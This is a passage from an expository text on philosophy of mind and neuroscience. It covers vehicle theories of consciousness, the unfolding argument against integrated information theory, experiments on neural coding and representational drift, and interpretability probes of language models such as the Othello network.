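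O'Brien and Opie call information explicit if each item has its own physically separate object with a single meaning. A stable activation pattern meets this condition, but the weights do not, because each weight helps to produce every pattern. They propose that the explicit information in the brain is conscious and the rest is unconscious. In this proposal, the shared storage that Ramsey and colleagues used to argue against beliefs explains the unconscious mind. Nobody experiences the stored knowledge, but it affects every response because the weights determine how the network reacts.

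O'Brien and Opie define a pattern as stable when the neurons in a network are all firing at constant rates. When a new input arrives, the activations in a network with feedback change rapidly and then settle. They exclude the period of change because the network does not yet have a definite pattern that could carry a meaning. They also point out that neurons fire at random rates even in dreamless sleep, so activity alone cannot be enough for experience. Since real networks can settle many times a second, a rapid series of separate patterns could still feel continuous.

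Under the proposed match, every element of experience is a stable pattern in the brain's networks, and every such pattern is an experience. A single moment of consciousness is then a collection of many experiences in different networks.

Brain damage provides some support for this picture. The neuroscientist Semir Zeki described a woman who lost the ability to see movement after damage outside the primary visual area. Tea looked frozen as she poured it, and she could not see the level rising in the cup. She could still perceive movement by hearing and touch, and the rest of her vision seemed normal. O'Brien and Opie conclude that the brain normally produces the experience of motion in the area that was damaged. But global workspace theory can also explain the case, because the damage may have destroyed the information about motion before the brain could broadcast it.

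The theory also offers an explanation of why some experiences are alike. People can distinguish at least 10,000 colours and judge which of two colours is more like a third. O'Brien and Opie suggest that these judgements reflect distances in activation space, with similar colours close together and red far from green. Seeing red and hearing a trumpet involve patterns in different networks, so distances within one space cannot explain how they differ. O'Brien and Opie instead compare the spaces themselves, which vary in number of dimensions and in a "shape" that depends on how the neurons are connected.

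How close a match this gives depends on what counts as the same pattern. Suppose two people's colour networks differ only by an inverted unit, so their firing rates differ but the distances between patterns are the same. If an experience is a particular set of firing rates, these two people never have the same experience of red. If it is a position relative to other patterns, they can have the same experience, but then many sets of firing rates correspond to one experience, so the mapping is many-to-one. O'Brien and Opie write that the physical pattern itself is the experience, which favours the first reading, but their explanation of similarity needs only relative positions. Within one brain, the match could be one-to-one on either reading.

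### How steady is stable?

Axel Cleeremans and Luis Jiménez, in a commentary published with O'Brien and Opie's article, complained that the theory does not specify how static a pattern has to be. Suppose a unit moves half the remaining distance towards 0.8 at each step. Starting from 0, it reaches 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.75, 0.775 and 0.7875, but never 0.8. If a unit counts as stable when it changes by less than 0.1 in a step, this one is stable from the fourth step. If the limit is 0.02, it is stable from the sixth. According to the theory, an experience begins when the network becomes stable, so its defenders need a reason to prefer one limit to another.

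In another commentary, Daniel Dennett and Chris Westbury argued that stability also depends on what is sampling the activity. For example, a unit might alternate between 0.2 and 0.8. A second network that samples it at every step receives a changing signal, but one that samples it at every other step receives a constant value. A third that averages over two steps gets a constant 0.5. If stability depends on the sampler, then whether a pattern is an experience depends on how other networks use it, which would turn the vehicle theory into a process theory.

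Firing rates raise the same difficulty. A neuron that fires steadily 50 times a second fires once every 20 milliseconds, so it has no meaningful firing rate over 5 milliseconds.

O'Brien and Opie argue that stability matters because a network can settle only if its input is steady enough, so stable patterns in one network make stable patterns possible in the next. This suggests a natural time scale, the time that real networks need to respond to each other. However, they also insist that a stable pattern is conscious whether or not it affects any other network. They can say that its usual effects show which time scale is relevant, but they would still have to explain why that time scale matters for experience. In their reply to the commentaries, *Putting content into a vehicle theory of consciousness* (1999), they listed stability among the main conceptual worries and continued to defend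 the theory.

### Stable patterns without experience

The theory matches every experience with a stable pattern and every stable pattern with an experience, so one clear case of such a pattern without an experience would refute it. Cleeremans and Jiménez suggested the pattern of activity across the eye's light receptors, which people never seem to be directly aware of. In *What's new here?*, Mangan raised a more general difficulty. Networks usually provide the most information once they have fully settled. If the theory is right, the brain's unconscious networks must work without fully settling, and Mangan found no evidence that they do.

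Experiments on hearing seemed to provide direct evidence that people process meaning unconsciously. In 1972 Lackner and Garrett asked people to paraphrase ambiguous sentences heard in one ear. Words played in the other ear influenced which meaning they chose, although afterwards nobody could report anything systematic about those words. O'Brien and Opie reply that people's attention may have slipped to the other ear, making them briefly conscious of words they then forgot. When other researchers controlled attention better, the effect did not appear.

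The psychologist Max Velmans cites a 1984 study in which Groeger asked people to complete the sentence "She looked ___ in her new coat", heard in one ear, with either "smug" or "cosy", while the word "snug" was played to the other ear. When "snug" was just loud enough to detect, people tended to choose "smug", which sounds similar. When it was too quiet to detect, they tended to choose "cosy", which is similar in meaning. This result is harder to explain by brief moments of awareness, because the quieter word should then have had a weaker version of the same effect rather than a different one.

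This is good evidence that the brain can process meaning unconsciously, but it does not quite refute the theory. O'Brien and Opie accept that unconscious information influences thought, but they think it does so through the weights, before a network settles. Groeger measured people's choices, so his results do not show whether any network had settled. Velmans counts information as already explicit if it is meaningful enough to influence behaviour. A customer whose waiter brings the bill before the menu knows at once that something is wrong, without consciously going through what normally happens in restaurants. O'Brien and Opie would call that knowledge non-explicit because it has no separate physical object. The two sides disagree partly because they use the word "explicit" differently, and only recordings of neurons could settle the rest of the disagreement.

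The psychologist Max Coltheart added that the theory may have changed less than it seems. O'Brien and Opie say that readers are conscious of the chair pressing against them even when they are not attending to it. Coltheart saw no difference between calling such states conscious but unattended and calling them unconscious, as most psychologists do.

### Correlation, identity and neural correlates

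Velmans would not accept that patterns of network activity and experiences are the same thing, even if they matched perfectly. He imagines a network whose activation space is unlike that of any human sense. Researchers could know the exact shape of this space and still have no idea what the network experienced, if anything. He concludes that having an experience must involve more than having a particular activation space. He prefers to say that the brain and the experience contain the same information in two forms, one that other people can observe and one that only the subject can.

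O'Brien and Opie anticipated this kind of objection. They answer that what people can coherently imagine changes as they learn more. Someone who knows nothing about relativity can imagine a particle overtaking a photon, but a physicist can show that the idea leads to absurdities. Perhaps a better understanding of activation patterns will make it equally impossible to imagine a pattern without its experience. For now this is only a hope, because nobody has an argument about activation spaces comparable to the one from relativity. Both sides accept that patterns and experiences could correspond closely, so the mapping claim does not depend on who is right.

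Neuroscientists can avoid the dispute by looking for neural correlates. In the usual definition, which goes back to Francis Crick and Christof Koch, a neural correlate of an experience is a minimal set of neural events jointly sufficient for it. "Sufficient" means the experience occurs whenever the events do, in a brain that is otherwise working normally. "Minimal" means that if any one of the events were removed, the rest would no longer be sufficient.

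Suppose that a person feels pain when two groups of neurons, *a* and *b*, are both active, and also when a third group, *c*, is active:

| Active groups | Pain? | Is this activity a neural correlate of pain? |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | No | No, because it is not sufficient |
| *a* and *b* | Yes | Yes |
| *c* | Yes | Yes |
| *a*, *b* and *c* | Yes | No, because it is not minimal |

Pain has two neural correlates in this example, and neither is necessary for it. The definition therefore allows many-to-one mappings. Finding a correlate of pain in healthy adults does not rule out a different one in an octopus, or in the same adults after a stroke. By contrast, O'Brien and Opie's theory would be false if an experience occurred without a stable pattern.

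Contextual emergence groups neural states by the mental states they accompany. The search for neural correlates similarly depends on knowing when someone is having a given experience, which researchers usually learn from people's reports or from measurements known to agree with such reports.

### The unfolding argument

The reliance on reports creates a problem for theories in which consciousness depends on how the parts of a system affect each other. The best known is integrated information theory. Its supporters start from features they think every experience has, such as being a unified whole, and derive a quantity called Φ (phi). Roughly, Φ measures how much of a system's influence on itself would disappear if the system were split into parts. According to the theory, a system is conscious if and only if Φ is greater than zero. Φ is always zero in a purely feedforward network, where signals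 never return to a unit they have already passed through.

Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, object that no experiment could support such a theory, because feedforward networks can do anything that networks with feedback, or recurrent networks, can do. A single unit is enough to show how this works. Suppose that a unit comes on if its present input is 1 or if it was on at the previous step. It then remembers whether it has ever received a 1. Three units in a row can do the same job for three inputs:

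1. The first unit comes on if the first input is 1.
2. The second comes on if the second input is 1 or the first unit is on.
3. The third comes on if the third input is 1 or the second unit is on.

If the inputs are 0, 1 and 0, the single unit is off, then turns on and stays on. The three units, in order, are off, on and on. Both networks give the same final answer for any three inputs, but no unit in the row ever affects itself. A row would need a thousand units to remember over a thousand steps. Unfolding also turns a sequence of states in one unit into a single pattern across several, so anyone trying to match experiences to patterns would find different patterns in the two networks.

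Doerig and colleagues rely on a more general theorem. With enough units, recurrent and feedforward networks can both approximate any input-output function as closely as anyone likes. Their argument is as follows:

1. Scientists study consciousness with physical measurements that depend on subjective reports.
2. For every recurrent system there is a feedforward system with the same input-output function, and the reverse.
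3. No experiment can tell apart two systems with the same input-output function, unless it measures their internal workings.
4. Internal measurements cannot show in advance which system is conscious, because the link between internal workings and consciousness is what scientists are trying to discover.
5. So if a theory implies that only one of the two systems is conscious, no experiment can confirm it.

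Stimulating the brain directly does not solve the problem, because Doerig and colleagues count the stimulation as another input. They conclude that integrated information theory is false if its supporters accept that the feedforward system is conscious too, and unscientific if they do not. *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) argues that the problem arises because the process that supposedly produces consciousness is not necessarily linked to a particular kind of behaviour.

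*From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) describes a small example for which researchers have calculated Φ. A recurrent network of four units has a Φ of 391.25, in the theory's own units. A computer of 117 units that relies less on feedback always produces the same output as the network, but its Φ is less than 6.

### Replies on behalf of the theory

Supporters of integrated information theory accepted the second premise long before the argument appeared. *Consciousness* (2014) describes feedforward networks that match recurrent ones over a limited number of steps, and classifies them as unconscious. On this view, behaviour is a good first guide to consciousness in naturally evolved animals, but no behavioural test can be conclusive for every possible system.

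Other replies concern what should count as evidence. Tsuchiya, Andrillon and Haun (2020), in *A reply to "the unfolding argument"*, call for a science of consciousness that goes beyond functionalism and behaviourism, which define mental states by what they do or by behaviour. Usher, Negro and colleagues (2023), in *When philosophical nuance matters*, propose restricting which systems scientists use to build a theory, but not their methods. Researchers could begin with healthy people, for example, and treat both their reports and their brain activity as evidence. They would later use the theory to make predictions about the unfolded copy of a human brain, rather than treat the copy as a counterexample from the start.

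These replies work against the fourth premise, which proves too much. An enormous table listing the right response to every possible sequence of inputs could produce the same reports as a person, yet it need not have a global workspace or any other interesting organisation. If internal measurements could never help decide between the two, nearly every theory of consciousness would be untestable, not only those about feedback.

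Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) respond in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument* that integrated information theory undermines itself. If two systems give the same reports but only one is conscious, then consciousness seems to make no difference to what either reports. Yet the theory's starting points come from people's reports of their own experience.

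A supporter of the theory can answer that reports may be reliable in people without being reliable in every possible system. Similarly, a photograph is good evidence that someone has a scar, even though a computer could generate the same picture of a person who does not exist. But people trust photographs because they know how cameras work, and supporters need a similar account of how Φ, or the structure it measures, affects what people report.

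O'Brien and Opie face the same challenge. They hold that a digital simulation of a network has no experiences, because the computer stores numbers describing the pattern, not the pattern itself. They compare the simulation to a simulated hurricane, which is not a hurricane. Cleeremans and Jiménez called this a matter of belief, since O'Brien and Opie gave no argument for it. A physical network and a perfect simulation of it would produce the same outputs, so no one could tell from their behaviour which had experiences.

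### Assessing AI systems without strict laws

These theories all assume that some rule links types of physical state to types of experience. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in 1970 that no strict law of this kind exists for toothaches or any other type of mental event. He accepted that each individual mental event is a physical event, but on his view one toothache might be one pattern of activity and the next a different one.

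In their report on assessing consciousness in AI systems, Chandaria and colleagues think that if Davidson were right, it would be harder but not impossible to identify which physical arrangements go with consciousness, because mental properties would still supervene on physical ones. Supervenience guarantees that an exact physical copy of a conscious person, in the same surroundings, is also conscious. But supervenience alone isn't enough to determine whether a system made of different parts, such as an AI, is conscious. For that, researchers need a rule that applies to both people and such systems.

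Chandaria and colleagues' method assumes that people can discover a lawlike mapping from a system's properties to its experience. The properties must determine the experience or at least predict it reliably. Reliable prediction is a weaker requirement than a strict law, so someone who agrees with Davidson might still be able to use the method. Chandaria and colleagues set aside views on which no such mapping exists or nobody could find it. They claim only that scientific assessment would be impossible if one of these views were true, not that the views are false.

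Davidson's reasons for denying that strict laws connect mental and physical states apply more naturally to beliefs than to experiences. He argued that people attribute beliefs to each other partly by asking what it would be rational for someone to believe, and that physics has no equivalent of this standard. But asking what is rational does little to settle whether someone has a toothache. The lack of strict laws may therefore be a more serious problem for matching beliefs to networks than for matching experiences.

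Researchers disagree about which properties a mapping between network activity and conscious states would depend on, if one exists. According to Chandaria and colleagues, Butlin and colleagues assumed computational functionalism in their 2023 and 2025 assessments. This is the view that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness, whatever the hardware. Integrated information theory is incompatible with that assumption, because different physical structures can carry out the same computation. Chandaria and colleagues instead distinguish five levels of description: behaviour, computation, physical causal structure, the functions of a living organism, and the organism's interaction with its environment. Users of their method weight each level and then judge how strong the evidence is at that level.

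For current language models, the results range from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on these choices. Chandaria and colleagues present the figures to show how much the assumptions matter, and warn against treating them as an established range for the probability that these models are conscious.

They set aside epiphenomenalism, among other views, which holds that experiences have no effects and so leave no evidence of the mapping. They include integrated information theory, at the level of physical causal structure. But Herzog and colleagues argue that this theory is itself a form of epiphenomenalism. If Herzog and colleagues are right, the method cannot assess it either.

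## Experiments on nervous systems

Theories that match experiences to patterns of activity need evidence about what real neurons do. Neuroscientists gather it by recording, silencing and simulating neurons. They observe a movement, a rhythm or a report and work out which neural activity goes with it, because none of these methods measures an experience.

### Silencing part of an eye-movement map

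When a monkey looks from one thing to another, its eyes jump in a movement called a saccade, which lasts 40 to 100 milliseconds. The superior colliculus, a structure in the midbrain, contains a map of these movements. Neurons at each point of the map fire most strongly before saccades of a certain size and direction. They also fire before similar saccades, so a large group of neurons is active for every saccade.

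In 1988 Lee, Rohrer and Sparks used lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, to silence a small part of this group temporarily. Saccades to the targets that the silenced neurons preferred still had the right size and direction. The monkeys would have been unable to look at those targets if each neuron were solely responsible for its own. Saccades to nearby targets landed too far from the point that the silenced neurons preferred.

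A weighted average predicts both results. Suppose three neurons prefer saccades of 10, 20 and 30 degrees and fire at rates of 1, 2 and 1 before a saccade of 20 degrees. The average of their preferred sizes, weighted by firing rate, is (10 × 1 + 20 × 2 + 30 × 1) ÷ 4 = 20. Silencing the 20-degree neuron gives (10 × 1 + 30 × 1) ÷ 2 = 20, so the saccade does not change. Silencing the 10-degree neuron gives (20 × 2 + 30 × 1) ÷ 3 ≈ 23.3, so the saccade shifts away from the silenced neuron's preferred size.

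Hölken uses this experiment to argue against linear causal explanation, but it is hardly an obstacle to explanation, since one line of arithmetic predicts where the eyes will go. The averaging is not additive, because it divides by the total activity. In the example, silencing the 10-degree neuron shifts the saccade by 3.3 degrees and silencing the 20-degree neuron does not shift it, but silencing both shifts it by 10 degrees. Hölken's description, in which the most active region of the map defines the target, fits less well. After the 10-degree neuron is silenced, the 20-degree neuron is still the most active, yet the saccade misses 20 degrees.

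Averaging is not the only rule that fits. Kasap and van Opstal (2019), in *Microstimulation in a spiking neural network model of the midbrain superior colliculus*, point out that the monkeys' saccades also became much slower, which averaging does not explain. They prefer a sum, in which every spike (a single firing of a neuron) moves the eyes a small fixed distance until the population has produced a set number of spikes. In the example, each spike could move the eyes by a quarter of its neuron's preferred size, and the movement could stop after four spikes:

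| Silenced neuron | Weighted average | Sum without a stopping rule | Sum that stops after four spikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20° | 20° | 20° |
| 10-degree neuron | 23.3° | 17.5° | 23.3°, taking a third longer |
| 20-degree neuron | 20° | 10° | 20°, taking twice as long |
| 30-degree neuron | 16.7° | 12.5° | 16.7°, taking a third longer |

Summing without a stopping rule always makes the saccade too short. With the rule, the remaining neurons fire for longer to reach the required total, so the eyes land in the same place as with averaging but arrive later. Simulations using this rule and recordings from about 150 cells reproduced the monkeys' errors. However, Van Opstal (2023), in *Neural encoding of instantaneous kinematics of eye-head gaze shifts*, acknowledges that neuroscientists still disagree about what the changes in firing rate during a saccade contribute.

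Whichever rule is right, many firing patterns send the eyes to the same place. Rates of 1, 2 and 1, of 1, 0 and 1, and of 0, 2 and 0 all give 20 degrees. This suggests a non-arbitrary way to group patterns. In The Transmitter's *Beyond Newtonian causation in neuroscience*, the geneticist Kevin Mitchell proposes that patterns belong together when the neurons that receive them respond in the same way. Fodor could not object that such a group is only a list, because its members have the same effect on those neurons. But Mitchell adds that different receiving neurons may group the same patterns differently, so one brain could have several correct groupings.

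The experiment does not show what the monkeys saw. The silenced neurons were helping to direct a movement, so a monkey could have seen a target exactly where it was and still missed it.

### Different circuits with the same rhythm

The stomatogastric ganglion is a small cluster of neurons that controls movements of a lobster's stomach. Some of its neurons produce the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups fire in turn. Because the circuit has so few neurons and such a regular output, researchers can study how precisely its settings must be fixed to produce a given result.

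Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) addressed this question in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* by simulating every combination of a limited set of options. Their model had three neurons and seven synapses. They used five or six versions of each neuron and five or six strengths for each synapse, from no connection at all to one that almost completely controls the receiving neuron while it is active. They then applied stricter and stricter requirements to the rhythms:

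| Requirement | Circuits that met it |
|---|---|
| None | 20,250,000 |
| The neurons fire in the right order, with the right overlaps and gap | 4,047,375 |
| Fifteen features of the rhythm are also within the normal range of 99 real lobsters | 452,516 |
| All fifteen features are within 10 per cent of those of one chosen medium-speed circuit | 633 |

Even in the last group, most synapses varied from the weakest setting to the strongest. A few settings mattered on their own. One synapse was almost always weak in the circuits with a lobster-like rhythm, and the speed of the rhythm depended mainly on which version of the pacemaker neuron the circuit had. The effect of the other settings depended on how they were combined. Circuits with identical synapses could behave quite differently if their neurons differed.

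This many-to-one mapping holds up fairly well against Bechtel and Mundale's objection about mismatched levels of detail. Prinz and colleagues made the higher-level description much finer, which eliminated most of the circuits but still left hundreds of very different ones. A description that included every voltage at every moment might leave only one, but a lobster's stomach probably doesn't need that much precision. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* (2022) also gives a general reason to expect such results. A circuit has many more adjustable settings than its output has features, so different settings are bound to produce similar outputs.

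A simulation can show only that such variety is possible. Prinz and colleagues called their circuits semi-realistic, and noted that fewer might pass if they also had to work with the chemicals that adjust real neurons. In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich critically examine the inference to real animals, including whether a database of models suits the question. Measurements provide some independent support. In *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance*, Marder (2018) reports that many important settings vary two- to sixfold in real crustacean circuits, which is considerable but far less than in the simulations.

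Newer models have produced similar variety. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (2026) describes a set of circuits with matching rhythms in which 7 of the 15 settings covered more than 94 per cent of their permitted range.

Circuits with similar rhythms may respond differently when conditions change. In *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, Fournier, Alonso and Marder (2025) built 100 model circuits with similar rhythms but different settings. They randomly changed each circuit's settings 1,000 times for each size of change and counted how often the rhythm survived. All 100 circuits tolerated changes to their synapses better than changes to the neurons' own electrical properties, but some were much more robust than others. Real crabs show something similar. According to Marder,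 their rhythms all withstand large changes in conditions such as temperature and acidity, and differences between the animals appear only when extreme changes make the rhythms collapse.

Whether two such circuits are in the same state therefore depends on whether their state includes how they would behave under stress. The same question arose for networks A and B with sentences outside their training.

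These circuits are a better guide to standing mental states than to occurrent ones, because their settings are like a trained network's weights. The simulations matched settings to patterns of activity but did not link those patterns to anything mental, so they do not show whether one thought can have several activation patterns.

### Neurons that respond to one person

The most direct evidence about thoughts comes from people with severe epilepsy. Surgeons sometimes implant electrodes in their brains to find where the seizures start, and researchers can then record from neurons while the patients look at pictures or talk. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded from 993 units in the medial temporal lobes of eight patients. A unit is one neuron or a few whose signals the researchers could not separate.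 The medial temporal lobe includes the hippocampus and is important for memory.

The patients first saw about 94 pictures of famous people, buildings, animals and objects. They later saw between three and eight different pictures of each person or thing that a unit had responded to. In these later sessions, 132 units responded to at least one picture, and each responded to about 3 per cent of the pictures on average. For 51 units, firing picked out all the pictures of one person or thing better than it picked out any of 99 random sets of pictures.

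One of these units responded to all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own. Another responded to the actress Halle Berry in photographs, in a drawing, in costume as Catwoman and to her written name. A third recording, from several neurons together, showed responses to the Sydney Opera House and to the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had mistaken for the opera house. This recording is especially relevant to the mapping claim because the activity matched what the patient took the building to be. The buildings' partial resemblance cannot fully explain the result, because the same neurons responded to the words "Sydney Opera" and not to "Eiffel Tower".

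Quian Quiroga and colleagues reject the idea that these cells are the grandmother neurons of the textbook example, despite the resemblance. Eight of the 51 units responded to two different people or things. Finding so many responses in so short a time would also have been very unlikely if each neuron had only one trigger. Suppose a patient knows 10,000 people, places and things, and each neuron responds to exactly one of them. A random set of 94 would include the right one for fewer than 1 neuron in 100. The researchers chose some pictures after asking patients about themselves, which would improve the odds, but probably not enough to explain 132 responses from 993 units.

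A neuron may respond to several things because the person associates them with each other. Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, describe a neuron that responded to Mr. T and Dolph Lundgren, who both acted in *Rocky* films, but not to the films' star, Sylvester Stallone. They suggest that when someone connects two people in memory, the groups of neurons that encode those people overlap. The representation is still distributed, but it is sparse, with a small proportion of the neurons encoding each item. A single neuron would not be enough to identify Mr. T, but a group could be.

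Other researchers have proposed that some of these neurons respond to visual similarity rather than to concepts. Arruda and Quian Quiroga reply that the evidence for this came from showing each picture only once, and that the responses began too late to be part of visual perception. Some of the neurons also respond to written names, which supports the view that those neurons respond to concepts.

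If a neuron represents a person in general, it should respond to that person in any context. Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues tested this with 737 units in nine patients in *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses* (2025). Each patient learned four short stories, usually two about each of two people. Of the 33 units that responded more to one person or place than to the other, 32 responded about equally in both stories about that person or place. The researchers recorded 22 of these units again while the patients told the stories from memory. Sixteen still distinguished the people or places without a picture of them on the screen, and none distinguished the stories.

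A computer program that used all the recorded units identified the person or place featured in a story in 84 per cent of cases, but identified the story itself in only 46 per cent, which is no better than guessing between two. Yet the patients learned to tell all four stories correctly, so their brains must have distinguished them. Failing to find information in a few hundred neurons is therefore weak evidence that the brain lacks it.

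Finding information in neurons also doesn't show what those neurons contribute. The researchers didn't silence the cells in either experiment to see what would change. Quian Quiroga and colleagues note that people who lose parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides can generally still perceive pictures normally. The cells are therefore unlikely to be the basis of seeing Jennifer Aniston's face, and may have more to do with remembering who she is.

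### Neurons that change while behaviour stays the same

Rey and colleagues recorded each patient over a short period, but experiments on mice have followed the same neurons for much longer. In 2017 Driscoll and colleagues tracked several hundred neurons in the posterior parietal cortex for a month while mice repeatedly navigated a virtual maze. According to *Multiple Approaches to the Investigation of Cell Assembly in Memory Research*, the relation between each neuron's activity and the task was mostly stable within a day but changed greatly over weeks. Different neurons came to indicate where the mouse was and which kind of trial it was doing. Neuroscientists call this representational drift. *Stable task information from an unstable neural population*, a later paper from the same research group, adds that drift occurs even in brain areas that an animal needs for a task, long after it has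 learned the task.

A stable code can survive such changes if they cancel out for whatever reads the activity. Suppose that two neurons fire at these rates when a mouse turns left or right:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1, left turn | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Day 1, right turn | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Day 20, left turn | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Day 20, right turn | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The sum, a linear readout of the two neurons, is the same on both days, and the distance between the left and right patterns remains 3. Someone who recorded only neuron 1 would still conclude that the code had disappeared by day 20. If neuron 2 had instead reached only 2 and 0.5 on day 20, the sum for a left turn would have dropped to 2, and whatever received it would have had to adjust.

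Real populations seem to fall somewhere between these cases. In Driscoll and colleagues' mice, the population carried stable information about the task for more than a week, although individual neurons changed. Over longer periods, the population code can change too. In *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout*, Micou and O'Leary (2026) ask how the rest of the brain might keep up, and their answer depends on how neurons drift. If every neuron changed slightly all the time, it would be hard to tell which had become unreliable. If a few changed abruptly while the rest stayed the same, a readout could still get the correct turn from the majority and use it to correct its weights for the others. Micou and O'Leary found that drift in the parietal and visual cortex of animals does not behave like a steady accumulation of small random changes, and showed that an adaptive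 readout can take advantage of abrupt changes.

So the population can preserve a code, but perhaps only for a receiver that keeps learning. Whether it does may also depend on the kind of information. Franco and Goard (2024), in *Differential stability of task variable representations in retrosplenial cortex*, used linear classifiers to follow three aspects of a task in another part of the mouse brain, and found that some neurons there were more stable from day to day than others. *Information theoretic measures of neural and behavioural coupling predict representational drift* (2026) likewise notes that some neurons keep the same preferences for days while others change quickly.

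The cause of drift is uncertain. Many researchers attribute it to synapses that keep changing after an animal has learned a task. *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity* (2025) describes a simulation in which synapses stay fixed and only the neurons' excitability varies. Individual neurons still leave or rejoin the active group, while feedback among them keeps the population code stable.

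Some apparent drift may simply reflect changes in behaviour that the researchers did not measure. *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* (2026) reports an experiment in which people looked freely at pictures in six sessions while researchers tracked their eyes. Their eye movements changed systematically over time, even without a task. Different eye movements send different signals to the brain, and the resulting changes in activity can resemble drift. A mouse that makes the same turns every day may likewise have changed how it looks at the maze.

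Drift would be a serious problem for the version of O'Brien and Opie's theory that identifies an experience with a particular set of firing rates. If a mouse has the same experience of the maze in the fourth week as in the first, but with different neurons active, the experience cannot be a set of firing rates. It could still be a position relative to other patterns, since these relations can survive drift, as they do in the table. But this argument assumes that the experience stays the same, and the experiments show only that the behaviour does. The maze might gradually come to look or feel different to a mouse that still turns the right way. Rolls is careful about a similar gap, using neural recordings to explain mental events such as recognising a face but deliberately leaving felt experience out of that account.

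Human volunteers could at least say whether the maze seemed the same to them. But they would have to compare it with their memory of earlier weeks, and the neurons behind that memory might have drifted too.

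## Finding concepts and beliefs inside language models

Ramsey, Stich and Garon conceded that a network could store separate beliefs in a hidden code, but their Network A was too small to show whether that is likely. Language models have billions of weights and can answer questions about almost anything, so they are a better place to look for such a code.

A language model predicts the next token of a text. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) describes the usual design. The model converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and then updates the vectors in layer after layer. Each layer has two steps. The first, attention, adds information from earlier tokens to each token's vector. In "The cat sat", for example, the vector for "sat" can come to encode that the cat is the subject. In the second step, a small network with hidden units processes each vector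 separately. Interpretability researchers usually mean these hidden units when they talk about a model's neurons. Both steps add their results to the vector, and researchers call this running total the residual stream.

### Concepts, propositions and attitudes

The philosopher David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes finding a model's concepts from finding its beliefs and goals. A researcher might find that the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active in a model, but still not know whether the model represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans", which are propositions or instructions built from concepts.

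To identify a model's beliefs, we also need to know how it treats the propositions it represents. Suppose a model represents that banks often deny loans to members of a certain group. It might treat this as a fact about the world, as a goal, or as a supposition to reason from. Philosophers call believing, wanting and supposing propositional attitudes, because each is a relation to a proposition.

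Chalmers connects the problem with a thought experiment that David Lewis published in 1974. Lewis imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and asked how anyone could work out from these facts what Karl believes, wants and means. With a person this is hypothetical, since nobody has all the facts. With a neural network, researchers can record every weight and activation. Chalmers therefore proposes building a thought log, a system that lists a model's attitudes as they change. His example for a chess program has four entries:

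1. Goal: to win this game.
2. Judgement, held with a probability of 0.8: moving the queen to f8 will win.
3. Goal: to move the queen to f8.
4. Action: the queen moves to f8.

A complete log would be impossible, because anyone who believes that it is raining is arguably also disposed to believe endlessly many other things, such as "it is raining or the moon is made of cheese". Chalmers suggests recording only active judgements, or only the most significant attitudes. He would also like the log to link each attitude to the reasons that produced it. With such a log for Inspector Clouseau, we could see which of his beliefs led him to suspect the butler.

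Writing an entry requires knowing what a pattern of activity represents. Chalmers finds two main tests in the philosophical literature. A pattern represents cats under the information test if it tends to occur when cats are present, and under the use test if it affects later processing and behaviour in ways appropriate to cats. The computer scientist David Bau draws a similar distinction between what a network knows and what it uses in Persuasion's *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*. Many philosophers think a full theory needs both tests. The most popular theories also require facts about the system's surroundings, so a record of activations alone would not be enough under those theories.

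Chalmers does not assume that language models have minds. He is willing to log goals and models of the world in the thin sense in which a thermostat has a goal. He also thinks a connectionist system can have attitudes without being built around them, a view close to Egan's. But a thought log requires someone to find beliefs in the network, which Egan's defence of beliefs did not.

### Reading the board in an Othello network

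The simplest method is a probe, a classifier trained to detect one property from a network's activations. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives the example of a model with three neurons whose average activations, when the input is about cats, are 0.8, 0 and 0.35. These numbers define a direction in activation space, and a researcher can use them as the weights of a linear readout. A new input that produces (0.8, 0, 0.35) gets a score of 0.8² + 0.35² ≈ 0.76. One that produces (0.1, 0.9, 0.2) gets 0.08 + 0.07 = 0.15, so any threshold between the two scores separates these inputs.

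In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, such as F5, D6, C3, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. It learned to produce legal moves, although there are far too many possible games for it to have memorised them. They then trained probes to predict from the network's activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, the probes were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time, or about one square per board.

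This passes the information test but not the use test, since a network could contain information about the board without using it to choose moves. So the researchers altered the activations until a probe that had classified a square as black classified it as white, leaving the rest of the game unchanged. The network's next moves fit the altered board. As Chalmers notes, this is much stronger evidence that the network represents the board than a successful probe alone.

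Li and colleagues' most accurate probes had a hidden layer of their own, and purely linear probes did much worse. Later that year Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found that linear probes work well if they look for a different property, whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. The two properties are related in a familiar way:

| Does the disc belong to the player about to move? | Is black about to move? | Colour of the disc |
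|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Black |
| Yes | No | White |
| No | Yes | White |
| No | No | Black |

This is XOR with the outputs reversed. No weighted sum of the first two columns gives the third, so a network that encodes whose disc it is and whose turn it is can determine every disc's colour without having a linear readout for any of them. Anyone who tried only linear probes for black and white would wrongly conclude that the network had no simple representation of the board.

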